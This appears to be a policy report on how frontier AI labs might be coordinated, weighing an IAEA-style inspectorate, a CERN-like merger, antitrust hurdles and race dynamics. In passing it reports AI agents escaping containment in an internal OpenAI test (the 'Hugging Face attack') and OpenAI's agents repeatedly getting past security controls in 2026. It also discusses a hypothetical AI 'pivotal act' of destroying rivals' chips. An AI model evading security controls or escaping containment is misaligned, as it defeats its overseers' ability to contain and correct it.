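OpenAI then published far more detail in a single month. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised to push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The fuller plan followed on 21 September in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Safety institutes in ten or so countries would help set standards through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. According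 to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the standards could cover three areas:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI does on its own inside a company
- which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity

An OpenAI official said the incident standards should cover accidents during testing as well as after release (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*). This matters because the July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

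On 23 September Altman took these ideas to the UN Security Council. He asked for common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that companies shouldn't train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control.

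OpenAI has become much more specific about what to measure and report, while asking for less power over the companies being measured. It wrote on 21 September that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". The 2023 authority would have had at least some of those powers. National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI has never given a figure for the threshold, or said which countries would run the agency or what would happen to a lab that refused an inspection.

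Starting with common standards is defensible, because inspectors need an agreed way to measure things before they can enforce a limit. The standards could be the first stage of a stronger body, but they could also be the last, since OpenAI has published no timetable for going further. If Altman wants a real inspectorate, as his remarks to staff suggest, backing it would mean returning to something like the 2023 text and filling in what it left out.

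### How the IAEA works

The IAEA opened in 1957. A country joins by accepting the agency's statute, which is a treaty, but inspectors can't enter its nuclear plants until it signs a separate safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign one covering all its nuclear material.

The country first declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then compare the operator's books with the physical stock, weighing and sampling the material. They put seals on containers and install cameras so that they can tell if someone has moved anything between visits. They aim to notice in time if enough material to make a bomb has gone missing. For planning purposes, the IAEA sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

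This system works much better on declared material than on secret material. Iraq had a safeguards agreement and still ran a hidden weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to safeguards agreements that gives inspectors more information and quicker access to undeclared sites.

If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's board of 35 countries can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can't close a plant or punish a government. The Council can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993 and again in 2003, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

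The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, so under a similar AI agency OpenAI would be in the position of a company that runs a reactor. The United States would sign the agreement, and American law would require OpenAI to admit inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept full safeguards. Two of them, the United States and China, have accepted inspections only at civilian sites they offer. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would defeat its purpose by exempting the two leading AI countries.

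### What inspectors would count

Specialised chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of them, only a few companies can make the best ones, and the data centres that hold them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore track computing power much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a lab declares a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. If the chips run at 40% of top speed for 90 days, they perform:

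100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

If the lab has declared one training run of 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the inspector can ask what the chips did with the other two-thirds. The lab might answer that they were serving customers, and the inspector would need a way to check.

That check is the difficult part, because the same chips can train a model, run it for customers or run thousands of AI agents doing research, and inspectors can't tell which by counting chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the lab would keep a record of its training, including copies of the model saved at different points. Inspectors would match the fingerprints to the record and rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training.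 If a stretch did not produce the recorded result, they would know the lab had misreported the run.

More recent research is cautiously encouraging. Ben Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others only after a large investment in new equipment. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent layers of checking. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to get past several layers at once. But Baker and colleagues warned that some of the technology had yet to be built or properly tested.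 The layers that rely on people are probably the most useful for an agreement in the next year or two, because they need the least new hardware.

The comparison with uranium also fails in a way that better equipment won't fix. A bomb needs about as much uranium today as it did decades ago, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the requirement halved every year (another invented figure), a limit set in 2027 would have to fall to an eighth by 2030 to catch the same models, and it would then apply to many more companies. OpenAI's 2023 post allowed for a capability threshold instead, but capability is harder to measure than computing power.

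A trained model is also a file that a thief can copy endlessly and a developer can't take back once it's published, so an agency would have to act during training or before release. It would also need to monitor more than the size of training runs. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A cap on training would not have prevented the escape, but an inspector with authority over how labs contain unreleased models might have.

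### Protecting secrets and ordering a halt

OpenAI's most valuable secrets are its model files and research methods. A foreign inspector who could copy either would be a serious risk, and both Washington and the company's investors would object to that access. The IAEA faces a similar problem at enrichment plants, which it handles with confidentiality rules and limits on what inspectors see. A country can also refuse a particular inspector.

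An AI agency could limit access further by automating most of the inspection. In a version of Shavit's check, the rerun would take place on a sealed set of computers that both sides had examined beforehand. The inspectors would learn only whether the result matched, and would never handle the model. But the sealed computers would be an obvious target for spies, and OpenAI would have to trust equipment that rival governments had helped to approve. This is a serious concern, given how often OpenAI's own agents got past security controls in 2026. Those incidents also make it harder for the company to object that outsiders would be the weak point.

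Halting a training run is more a political problem than a technical one. If the agency worked like the IAEA, it could report a lab's violations to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any action against an American lab and China could veto any action against a Chinese one. An order to stop would therefore have to come from the lab's own government. The United States could agree by treaty to stop a training run whenever the agency found a violation, and Congress could write that commitment into law. Otherwise, the agency could only publish its findings and hope that embarrassment led someone to act.

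Even that would be useful, because OpenAI would have much less reason to carry on if it could see from an inspector's report that Anthropic and the Chinese labs had stopped. But that arrangement falls well short of the 2023 proposal, in which the authority itself could restrict deployment.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US government opposes the strong version. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Altman spoke to the Security Council, that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said America was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. At the Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of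 the meeting.

OpenAI's September proposal fits this position better than an inspectorate would, because it gives the United States the leading role and leaves the law to national governments. OpenAI has also put domestic rules first, arguing in *Keeping America out in front on AI* that leadership abroad "starts with getting our own house in order".

The administration is willing to talk to China directly, however. The weekend before the UN meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a system for telling each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, Curi reported. Trump and Xi Jinping approved a version of it during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The Chinese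 government announced the same things but called the subject AI, as the two statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The White House had said the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

That wording gives neither country a right to inspect the other's labs. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature five years later, so a hotline can come before something stronger, though it may also lead to nothing more.

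China speaks more warmly of global governance. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in the summer that China would work through the UN on major questions about the future of AI, China Daily (2026) reported. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. China said the body would coordinate policy and help developing countries gain access to AI. That is very different from inspecting models, and China's support for such a body does not show that it would let foreigners examine its best ones. Fu also listed open-source cooperation among China's guiding principles, which would be awkward for an agency trying to restrict the release of model files.

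Other powerful countries also disagree. France and Russia both have vetoes on the Security Council, where France's foreign minister called for common rules within the UN, while Russia's representative said that each country should decide its own controls.

The UN's existing AI bodies can study and discuss the problem but can't inspect anyone. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess the evidence, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments meet. The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Stanciuc notes that the Council's September 2026 meeting was its first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

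### The case for an agency and the case against

The best argument for an agency is that its inspections could end the standoff in which each lab waits for the others to slow down first. OpenAI could slow down without relying on a rival's word, and an agency, unlike a merger, would leave several companies in the field.

The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA in the middle of the Cold War, so there is also a precedent for enemies agreeing to this. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and American pressure deserve much of the credit, but governments that accept a limit need some way to check on their neighbours too, and the IAEA provides it for nuclear material. Altman made a similar appeal to the Council, saying that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful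 new technology", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Amodei, Altman's main rival, wants some of the same mechanisms. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he told the Council that countries should have ways to evaluate frontier AI and verify what others are doing. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

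The most serious objection is that an agency could take too long to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being more than three and a half years later, in July 1957. If OpenAI backed an AI agency in October 2027 and governments worked at the same pace, it would open in the middle of 2031, more than three years after OpenAI's March 2028 research target. The treaty that made full IAEA safeguards a general obligation came only in 1970.

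Supporters can reply that an AI agency doesn't need nearly 200 signatures to begin. A handful of countries host most of the frontier labs and advanced chips. The United States and China could sign an agreement first, and safety institutes could carry out the first inspections. This is a good answer to the concern about speed, but the plan would then depend on two governments, one of which has just told the UN that it rejects global regulation.

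Countries that stay out would be another problem. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Members of an AI agency could refuse to sell advanced chips to any country that did not accept inspections. That would put some pressure on those countries while so few companies make the best chips, but less on China, which produces its own. Lehane himself expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. An agency might therefore make the leading developers more cautious for several years without keeping dangerous abilities scarce permanently.

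OpenAI is worse placed to answer the objection that rules would favour incumbents than any other. Audits and secure data centres cost money that OpenAI has and a new company may not. A limit on capability would also tend to keep the leading companies, including OpenAI, ahead. Altman told the Council that standards should not lock in incumbents, and both the 2023 post and Lehane's would exempt developers well below the frontier. But a challenger would lose that exemption and face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

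The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same flaw, because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the rest had to do without. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. Countries without a frontier lab would probably want something similar before agreeing to limits that kept American and Chinese companies ahead. OpenAI might have to offer the agency's members cheap access to its models or computing power. None of OpenAI's published proposals includes such an offer, but it would be a natural demand in a negotiation.

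Some people will also fear that an agency able to see into every large data centre could become a tool of surveillance, or of whichever government came to dominate it. Baker and colleagues call for guardrails against abuse and concentrated power. OpenAI's leaders raised a related concern in 2023, when they wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime". An agency that watched only the largest sites would be less intrusive, but also easier to evade.

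The case for inspection and shared reporting is strong, and the technical obstacles look manageable for the largest sites. But there is little reason to expect that an agency with the power to order a halt will exist in the time OpenAI thinks it has, because neither of the two governments that matter most has offered to accept such an order.

### What OpenAI could do by October 2027

OpenAI could do a lot without waiting for a treaty. The easiest step would be to publish a full proposal that sets out what size of project the agency should cover, whether inspectors could examine unreleased models, and who could order work to stop. OpenAI would then find it harder to claim later that standards alone amount to an agency.

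OpenAI could also start following the rules it proposed, as its leaders suggested companies should in 2023. It has already made a small start with the pilot review by METR and Redwood Research. It could give outside evaluators a standing right of access and permission to publish their findings, and declare its largest training runs to the safety institutes of several countries. It could design new data centres with room for monitoring equipment, which is usually easier than adding it later. It could also promise to stop at an agreed point if its main rivals did the same and inspectors confirmed it, which would still allow it to refuse to let those rivals gain on it.

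OpenAI could agree with other labs to use common incident reports and to give the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI a real right to inspect its members. The authority, like the body Hassabis proposed in July, is modeled on the US brokerage regulator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It could test inspection methods before governments adopted them, but it would cover only the companies that joined, and they could leave.

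Only governments can force an unwilling lab to accept inspection. They alone can ratify a treaty, give foreign inspectors a legal right of entry, make chip exports depend on cooperation and enforce an order to stop. For Chinese labs, that means the Chinese government. OpenAI could be open to inspectors by October 2027 and still have no way to see inside other labs.

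## What would a merger of the leading labs require?

A merger would remove the need to see inside rival labs, because their researchers would all work for the same organisation. But people use the phrase for three different arrangements:

- In a corporate merger, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and perhaps others would become one company with one set of shareholders.
- In a joint research body, the labs would stay separate but do their most advanced research in an organisation they owned together.
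- In a government-led project, one or more governments would pay for the work and control it, and the labs' researchers and equipment would move into it.

Altman's "Demis plan", as leaked, could be a corporate merger or a joint research body. It would supply models to the participating countries, which suggests some role for governments, but the leaked accounts don't include what they would pay or decide. CERN, which the plan is supposedly based on, is a government-led project.

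### CERN as a model

CERN runs particle accelerators on the border between France and Switzerland. It began with a treaty among twelve governments, and by 2025 it had 25 member states. Each pays according to the size of its economy, and together they contribute well over a billion Swiss francs a year. Each member can send two delegates to CERN's council, typically a government official and a scientist, but has one vote. The council approves the budget and appoints the director-general. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

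Governments agreed to this because no European country could easily afford the largest accelerators alone, and because the discoveries had little immediate commercial or military value. The leading AI labs, by contrast, already raise enough money to compete separately. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $20 billion, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, or roughly ten times CERN's annual budget. The labs' models are also valuable products and potential weapons, so a merged lab could hardly publish them as CERN publishes its physics.

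CERN took nearly five years to set up after the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed it in December 1949. Neither the United States nor China has ever been a full member, although the United States helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider. CERN could do its research without them as full members, but an AI project that lacked either country would exclude some of the world's strongest labs.

Buying the labs would cost far more than building accelerators. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings alone were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, roughly a hundred years of CERN's budget. The US government couldn't simply seize OpenAI. The Constitution requires compensation, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Hiring the labs as contractors would be cheaper. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project hired the chemical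 company DuPont to build and run its plutonium plant at Hanford, and DuPont remained privately owned.

### What Hassabis has proposed

Hassabis has described several versions of an AI CERN. In October 2023, shortly before a British summit on AI safety, he told The Guardian that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He wanted "a Cern for AI safety" to follow, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems, according to OODA Loop's extract from the interview. That CERN would have done safety research while the companies kept building their own models.

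At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he described a much larger project, an "international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the best minds would work together on the final steps to artificial general intelligence, with philosophers, economists and social scientists involved. He said this had always been his dream. When an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one, he said he thought so, but that a pause would be no use unless the whole world accepted at least some minimum standards.

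Governments and researchers have discussed similar ideas. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes an international research coalition inspired by CERN as an increasingly prominent proposal. But Hassabis himself sounded doubtful by April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he called international coordination "very hard with geopolitics as it is today" and pointed out that Google was only one of six or seven leading developers, with the Chinese labs to consider as well. The Wire's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, counts the CERN-like body among the failed experiments in governing AI that the book describes.

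In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would not require a merger, and each lab would keep its owners, researchers and products. Under his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the industry would pay most of the body's costs and the federal government would oversee it. Models from any country would be classed as "frontier" by their benchmark results. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and passing them could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

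The plan would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough, which is the closest the plan comes to ending the race. Hassabis hoped to have the body operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was already building a week later. Amodei instead wanted a federal agency that would have the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

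Hassabis could not commit Google to the "Demis plan" named after him. He signed the July plan as chief executive of Google DeepMind but gave up that post on 5 August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Google's *Featured authors* page now lists him as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Many reports are out of date, and Huxiu still called him the head of Google DeepMind in October. Committing Google would take Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, and Alphabet's board, with the support of the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of the votes.

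### American competition law

A corporate merger would need internal approval at each company, including from the OpenAI Foundation, and would also face review by the competition authorities. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If either agency has concerns, it can demand many more documents, and the companies must wait again after handing them over.

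The agencies would judge the deal under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". They don't have to show that any harm has already happened. To measure how concentrated a market is, they square each company's percentage share and add up the results. Suppose that three labs with 30%, 25% and 20% of a market merge (these shares are invented):

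- Before the merger, the three contribute 30² + 25² + 20² = 1,925 points.
- Afterwards, the combined company contributes 75² = 5,625 points.
- The merger therefore raises concentration by 3,700 points.

The government's 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the Trump administration kept in February 2025, presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and takes the total above 1,800. This merger would add 37 times the 100-point threshold. It would also easily exceed both limits in the more lenient 2010 guidelines, which were 200 and 2,500 points. The companies could try to rebut the presumption in court, but they would start at a large disadvantage.

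There are no agreed market shares for frontier AI. They depend on whether one counts revenue, users or the amount of computing the models do, and on how one treats models that Google builds into its other products. But better figures would hardly change the result. A merger of three equal-sized labs would add fewer than 100 points only if each had less than about 4% of the market.

The labs would presumably argue that competition between them is dangerous, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition led to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Court ruled that this was no defence under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law against agreements that restrain trade. It reasoned that an exception for potentially dangerous goods would amount to repealing the law. That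 ruling concerned an agreement between competitors, but a court would probably be just as unwilling to approve a merger on the grounds that competition is dangerous.

Google's participation would make approval even harder. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The next year, he rejected some of the harshest proposed remedies, partly because AI companies such as OpenAI had begun to give Google real competition. A merger would remove one of those competitors.

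A joint research body has better prospects. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not ban all cooperation between rivals, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition. If the partners notify the government, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual losses, rather than three times that amount.

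The act protects research the labs do together, but it generally does not protect a promise to stop doing research separately, except where members need the restriction to protect confidential information. The labs could therefore set up a shared institute and keep racing outside it with little legal risk. They would have much less protection if they agreed to close down their own frontier research, which is the part of the deal that would end the race.

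### Exemptions

The Defense Production Act of 1950 could fill some of this gap. Much of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is permanent. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow the terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

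The president could plausibly use section 708 for shared security work or even a temporary pause in training. It would be a poor basis for a merger, because agreements made under it expire after five years unless the government renews them, and a merger is meant to be permanent. The government would also have to present the plan as a matter of national defence, which would make it harder to invite other countries to join.

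Only an act of Congress could securely protect a full merger from antitrust law. Congress passed one in 1966 for the merger of America's two professional football leagues. The labs could lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has held that competitors don't break antitrust law by jointly petitioning the government. A government-owned project would have the least trouble with antitrust law, because the Sherman Act doesn't apply to the federal government itself.

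### Reviews abroad

American approval would not be enough. The European Commission reviews mergers between companies with large sales in the European Union, wherever they are headquartered, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority does the same for Britain. European rules give joint research between competitors a safe harbour only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and the three labs in the example would have 75%.

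China could also be an obstacle, since it would have reason to oppose a deal that combined its main rivals. The American chip company Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch firm NXP in 2018 because China's regulator had not approved it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, which weakens the case for a Chinese review, but Google and its suppliers do business there.

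These reviews can be slow even for a much less controversial deal. Microsoft announced its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in January 2022 and completed it 21 months later, after the British regulator had blocked the first version and the Federal Trade Commission had sued. If the labs signed a merger agreement in October 2027 and took as long to complete it, they would finish in July 2029. By then OpenAI expects to have had an automated AI researcher for more than a year.

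### OpenAI's earlier steps towards a merger

The "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter is the closest the company has come to a standing promise. Under the clause, OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it, on terms to be agreed case by case, but there is no mention of a merger. The other project must be "value-aligned", safety-conscious and close to building artificial general intelligence, for example with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause appears to stand, since the charter remained on OpenAI's website after Altman published his new principles in April 2026.

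By the lab leaders' forecasts, someone may soon reach that point. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough, ahead and safe. GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with Anthropic's best public model, so OpenAI can say that no rival is about to get there first. Altman has also said he doesn't know whether Anthropic's approach is safe. If he keeps to that view, the clause won't apply to Anthropic, the company best placed to trigger it.

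In the May 2023 post that proposed an agency like the IAEA, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also suggested a government-led project as one of two ways to coordinate the labs. The other was an agreement to limit how fast frontier AI improved each year, which the new agency could enforce. The post did not explain who would own the project's models or what the labs' investors would get.

OpenAI came closest to a merger in November 2023, in the days after its board dismissed Altman. The directors asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined both. Accounts differ on how the discussions began, and Sutskever, who was on the board, later testified that he didn't know which side had made the first approach. He opposed the merger but remembered the other directors as more open to it. Helen Toner, one of those directors, has disputed that.

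The episode is weak evidence that the labs could merge now. It happened in a crisis, while OpenAI had only an interim chief executive, and nobody had to put a price on either company or face a regulator. It does show that an OpenAI board once took the idea seriously and that the plan was clear about who would be in charge. Amodei would have led the combined company, a job Altman is unlikely to offer him.

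### Would a merger end the race?

The case for a merger is that a company with no rivals can wait. Hassabis told Axios in February 2025 that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). If one organisation ran all the leading labs, it could pause a training run without losing customers or researchers to another leading lab. It could also have every lab's best safety researchers work on the same models, and stop paying for several similar training runs. Its own managers would control the computers, so it wouldn't have to detect cheating from outside, as an agency would.

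The labs could get some of these benefits without merging. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. A joint institute could do this routinely, and it would preserve scrutiny from a competent outsider with a reason to look for faults, which a merged lab might lose. But it would do little to reduce the pressure to release the next model first, so supporters of a full merger are right that a merger would offer more.

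Whether a merger would be enough depends largely on China. A merger of American labs would leave DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others free to carry on. Supporters could answer that the combined lab would have a bigger lead and could give up part of it to be more cautious. That would work only while the lead lasted, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already startled the industry in July 2026. A merger might also intensify competition with China. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority and then turn it into a lasting advantage. Chinese officials who have read it could easily see a single American lab as the means of doing that.

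Admitting the Chinese labs would answer this objection, but the American and Chinese governments seem unlikely to agree to that by October 2027. A joint AI lab would give each country's engineers access to technology that the other's armed forces might use. CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, which shows that political rivals can share a laboratory, but the physicists were studying particles and expected to publish what they found.

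The most serious objection is that a merged lab would hold too much power. Defenders of a merger can propose a charter, a council on which each country has one vote, and a CERN-style ban on military work. Google DeepMind's history gives some reason to doubt such promises. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that its AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that a decade later the pledge was no longer in place and Google was selling AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis denied having compromised and said that the world had become more dangerous. He may be right about the world, but a merged lab's leaders could say the same when they wanted to drop a safeguard, and unhappy customers or staff would have no rival lab to turn to.

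The labs also have no agreed leader. Huxiu asks whether OpenAI would accept a body led by Google, or Google one led by OpenAI, and suggests that a merger would only move the struggle for power from the market into the organisation. The members could appoint an outsider for a fixed term, as CERN's council does. An outsider might satisfy the governments, but would also need the loyalty of several thousand researchers who chose to work for Altman, Amodei or Google.

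Anyone who disliked the result of the merger could leave and start a new lab, as Amodei and his colleagues did when they left OpenAI. Investors would probably back them, since the merger would leave few other labs to invest in. The race would then resume unless someone had the power to stop new labs from training frontier models. If the merged lab used its wealth to deny them chips, it would be carrying out the "Eliezer plan" that Altman called terrible. Otherwise governments would have to stop them, with licences, inspections and control over computing power. A lasting merger would therefore require many of the same powers as the international agency it was supposed to replace.

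## What remains if OpenAI backs neither?

If OpenAI backs neither an agency nor a merger, the race will continue, and it could go three ways. One company could get far enough ahead to stop the others. Several companies could keep competing under each country's own rules. Or the labs could agree to limit how capable their models become, as Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026. These outcomes can overlap, because national rules might not prevent one company from winning, and a government could turn the labs' limits into law.

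### Where the "Eliezer plan" comes from

Yudkowsky wrote about burning GPUs in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a June 2022 essay. He argued that it would not be enough for one careful lab to build a safe AI. Because chips are everywhere and research methods spread, several other groups could build an AI capable of destroying the world within a couple of years. The careful lab would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single very large action that stopped everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

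Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was "burn all GPUs". The AI would send out nanomachines, machines far too small to see, to find and destroy the chips. In the same passage, he wrote that he didn't advocate this and called it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that a pivotal act would need. He also thought it was a bad task to give an AI, because the nanomachines would have to work in a very complicated environment. He chose an example he could disown because he thought every real option was too far outside acceptable debate.

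He argued that an AI able to do something on this scale would be extremely dangerous if its makers had got its goals even slightly wrong, and he didn't believe that a weaker, safer AI could do the job. This is why he thinks the problem is so hard, and it would offer little comfort to a company looking for a way to win the race.

Altman has linked Yudkowsky's name to the path that Yudkowsky would probably like least. Yudkowsky has recommended something closer to a very strict international agency. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. He and Nate Soares argued for an international treaty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

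Altman's version also replaces the nanomachines with money. The leading company would buy the chips, data centres and electricity that its rivals need. Much of this could be legal. In 2007 the US Supreme Court considered a company accused of overbidding for raw materials to deprive its competitors of them. It ruled that such bidding breaks monopoly law only if it makes the company sell its own product at a loss, and the company will probably recover that loss later. A company with hugely profitable AI could outbid everyone without making a loss.

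One buyer can already strain the supply of memory chips. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers a month, roughly 40% of world output by common estimates. OpenAI wanted the memory for its own data centres, not to shut anyone out, but other buyers would have to compete for the rest.

Still, buying up the world's computing power would be slower than using nanomachines. Google designs its own AI chips, Chinese companies make theirs, and nobody has to sell the chips they already own. Governments would have time to notice a company trying this and stop it.

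### Could one firm win without anyone planning it?

Racing could leave one firm dominant even if every lab opposed that outcome. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees this as "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that this did not mean he thought researchers as a whole should greatly speed up their work. OpenAI is pursuing something that its chief scientist isn't sure everyone should pursue, partly because its rivals are pursuing it too, and those rivals can give the same reason.

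The pressure could increase soon. Pachocki has also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

An example with invented figures shows how a small lead might grow. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of its rival when it automates its research, and the automation makes that research four times as fast. Over the next three months it makes a year's worth of ordinary progress, while the rival makes three months' worth and reaches the point where it can automate too. By then the lead has grown from three months of ordinary progress to twelve.

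But the rival speeds up too, and is still only three months behind in calendar time. To end the race, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to take away the rival's chips, funding or staff, and three months is very little time to do that. A lead of a year or more would be much more dangerous, especially if investors decided the race was over and stopped funding everyone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic are about level, so a sudden victory for either looks unlikely for now. A slower victory seems more plausible, and it wouldn't require anyone to choose the "Eliezer plan" at any stage. One lab could get ahead while others pause for safety, then earn more, buy more computing power and perhaps gain the support of a government that wants a national champion.

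### A race under national rules

If October 2027 passes without a decision, OpenAI will most likely still be competing under American rules. The most recent of these is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI). Brockman attended for OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

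The Accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). At the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

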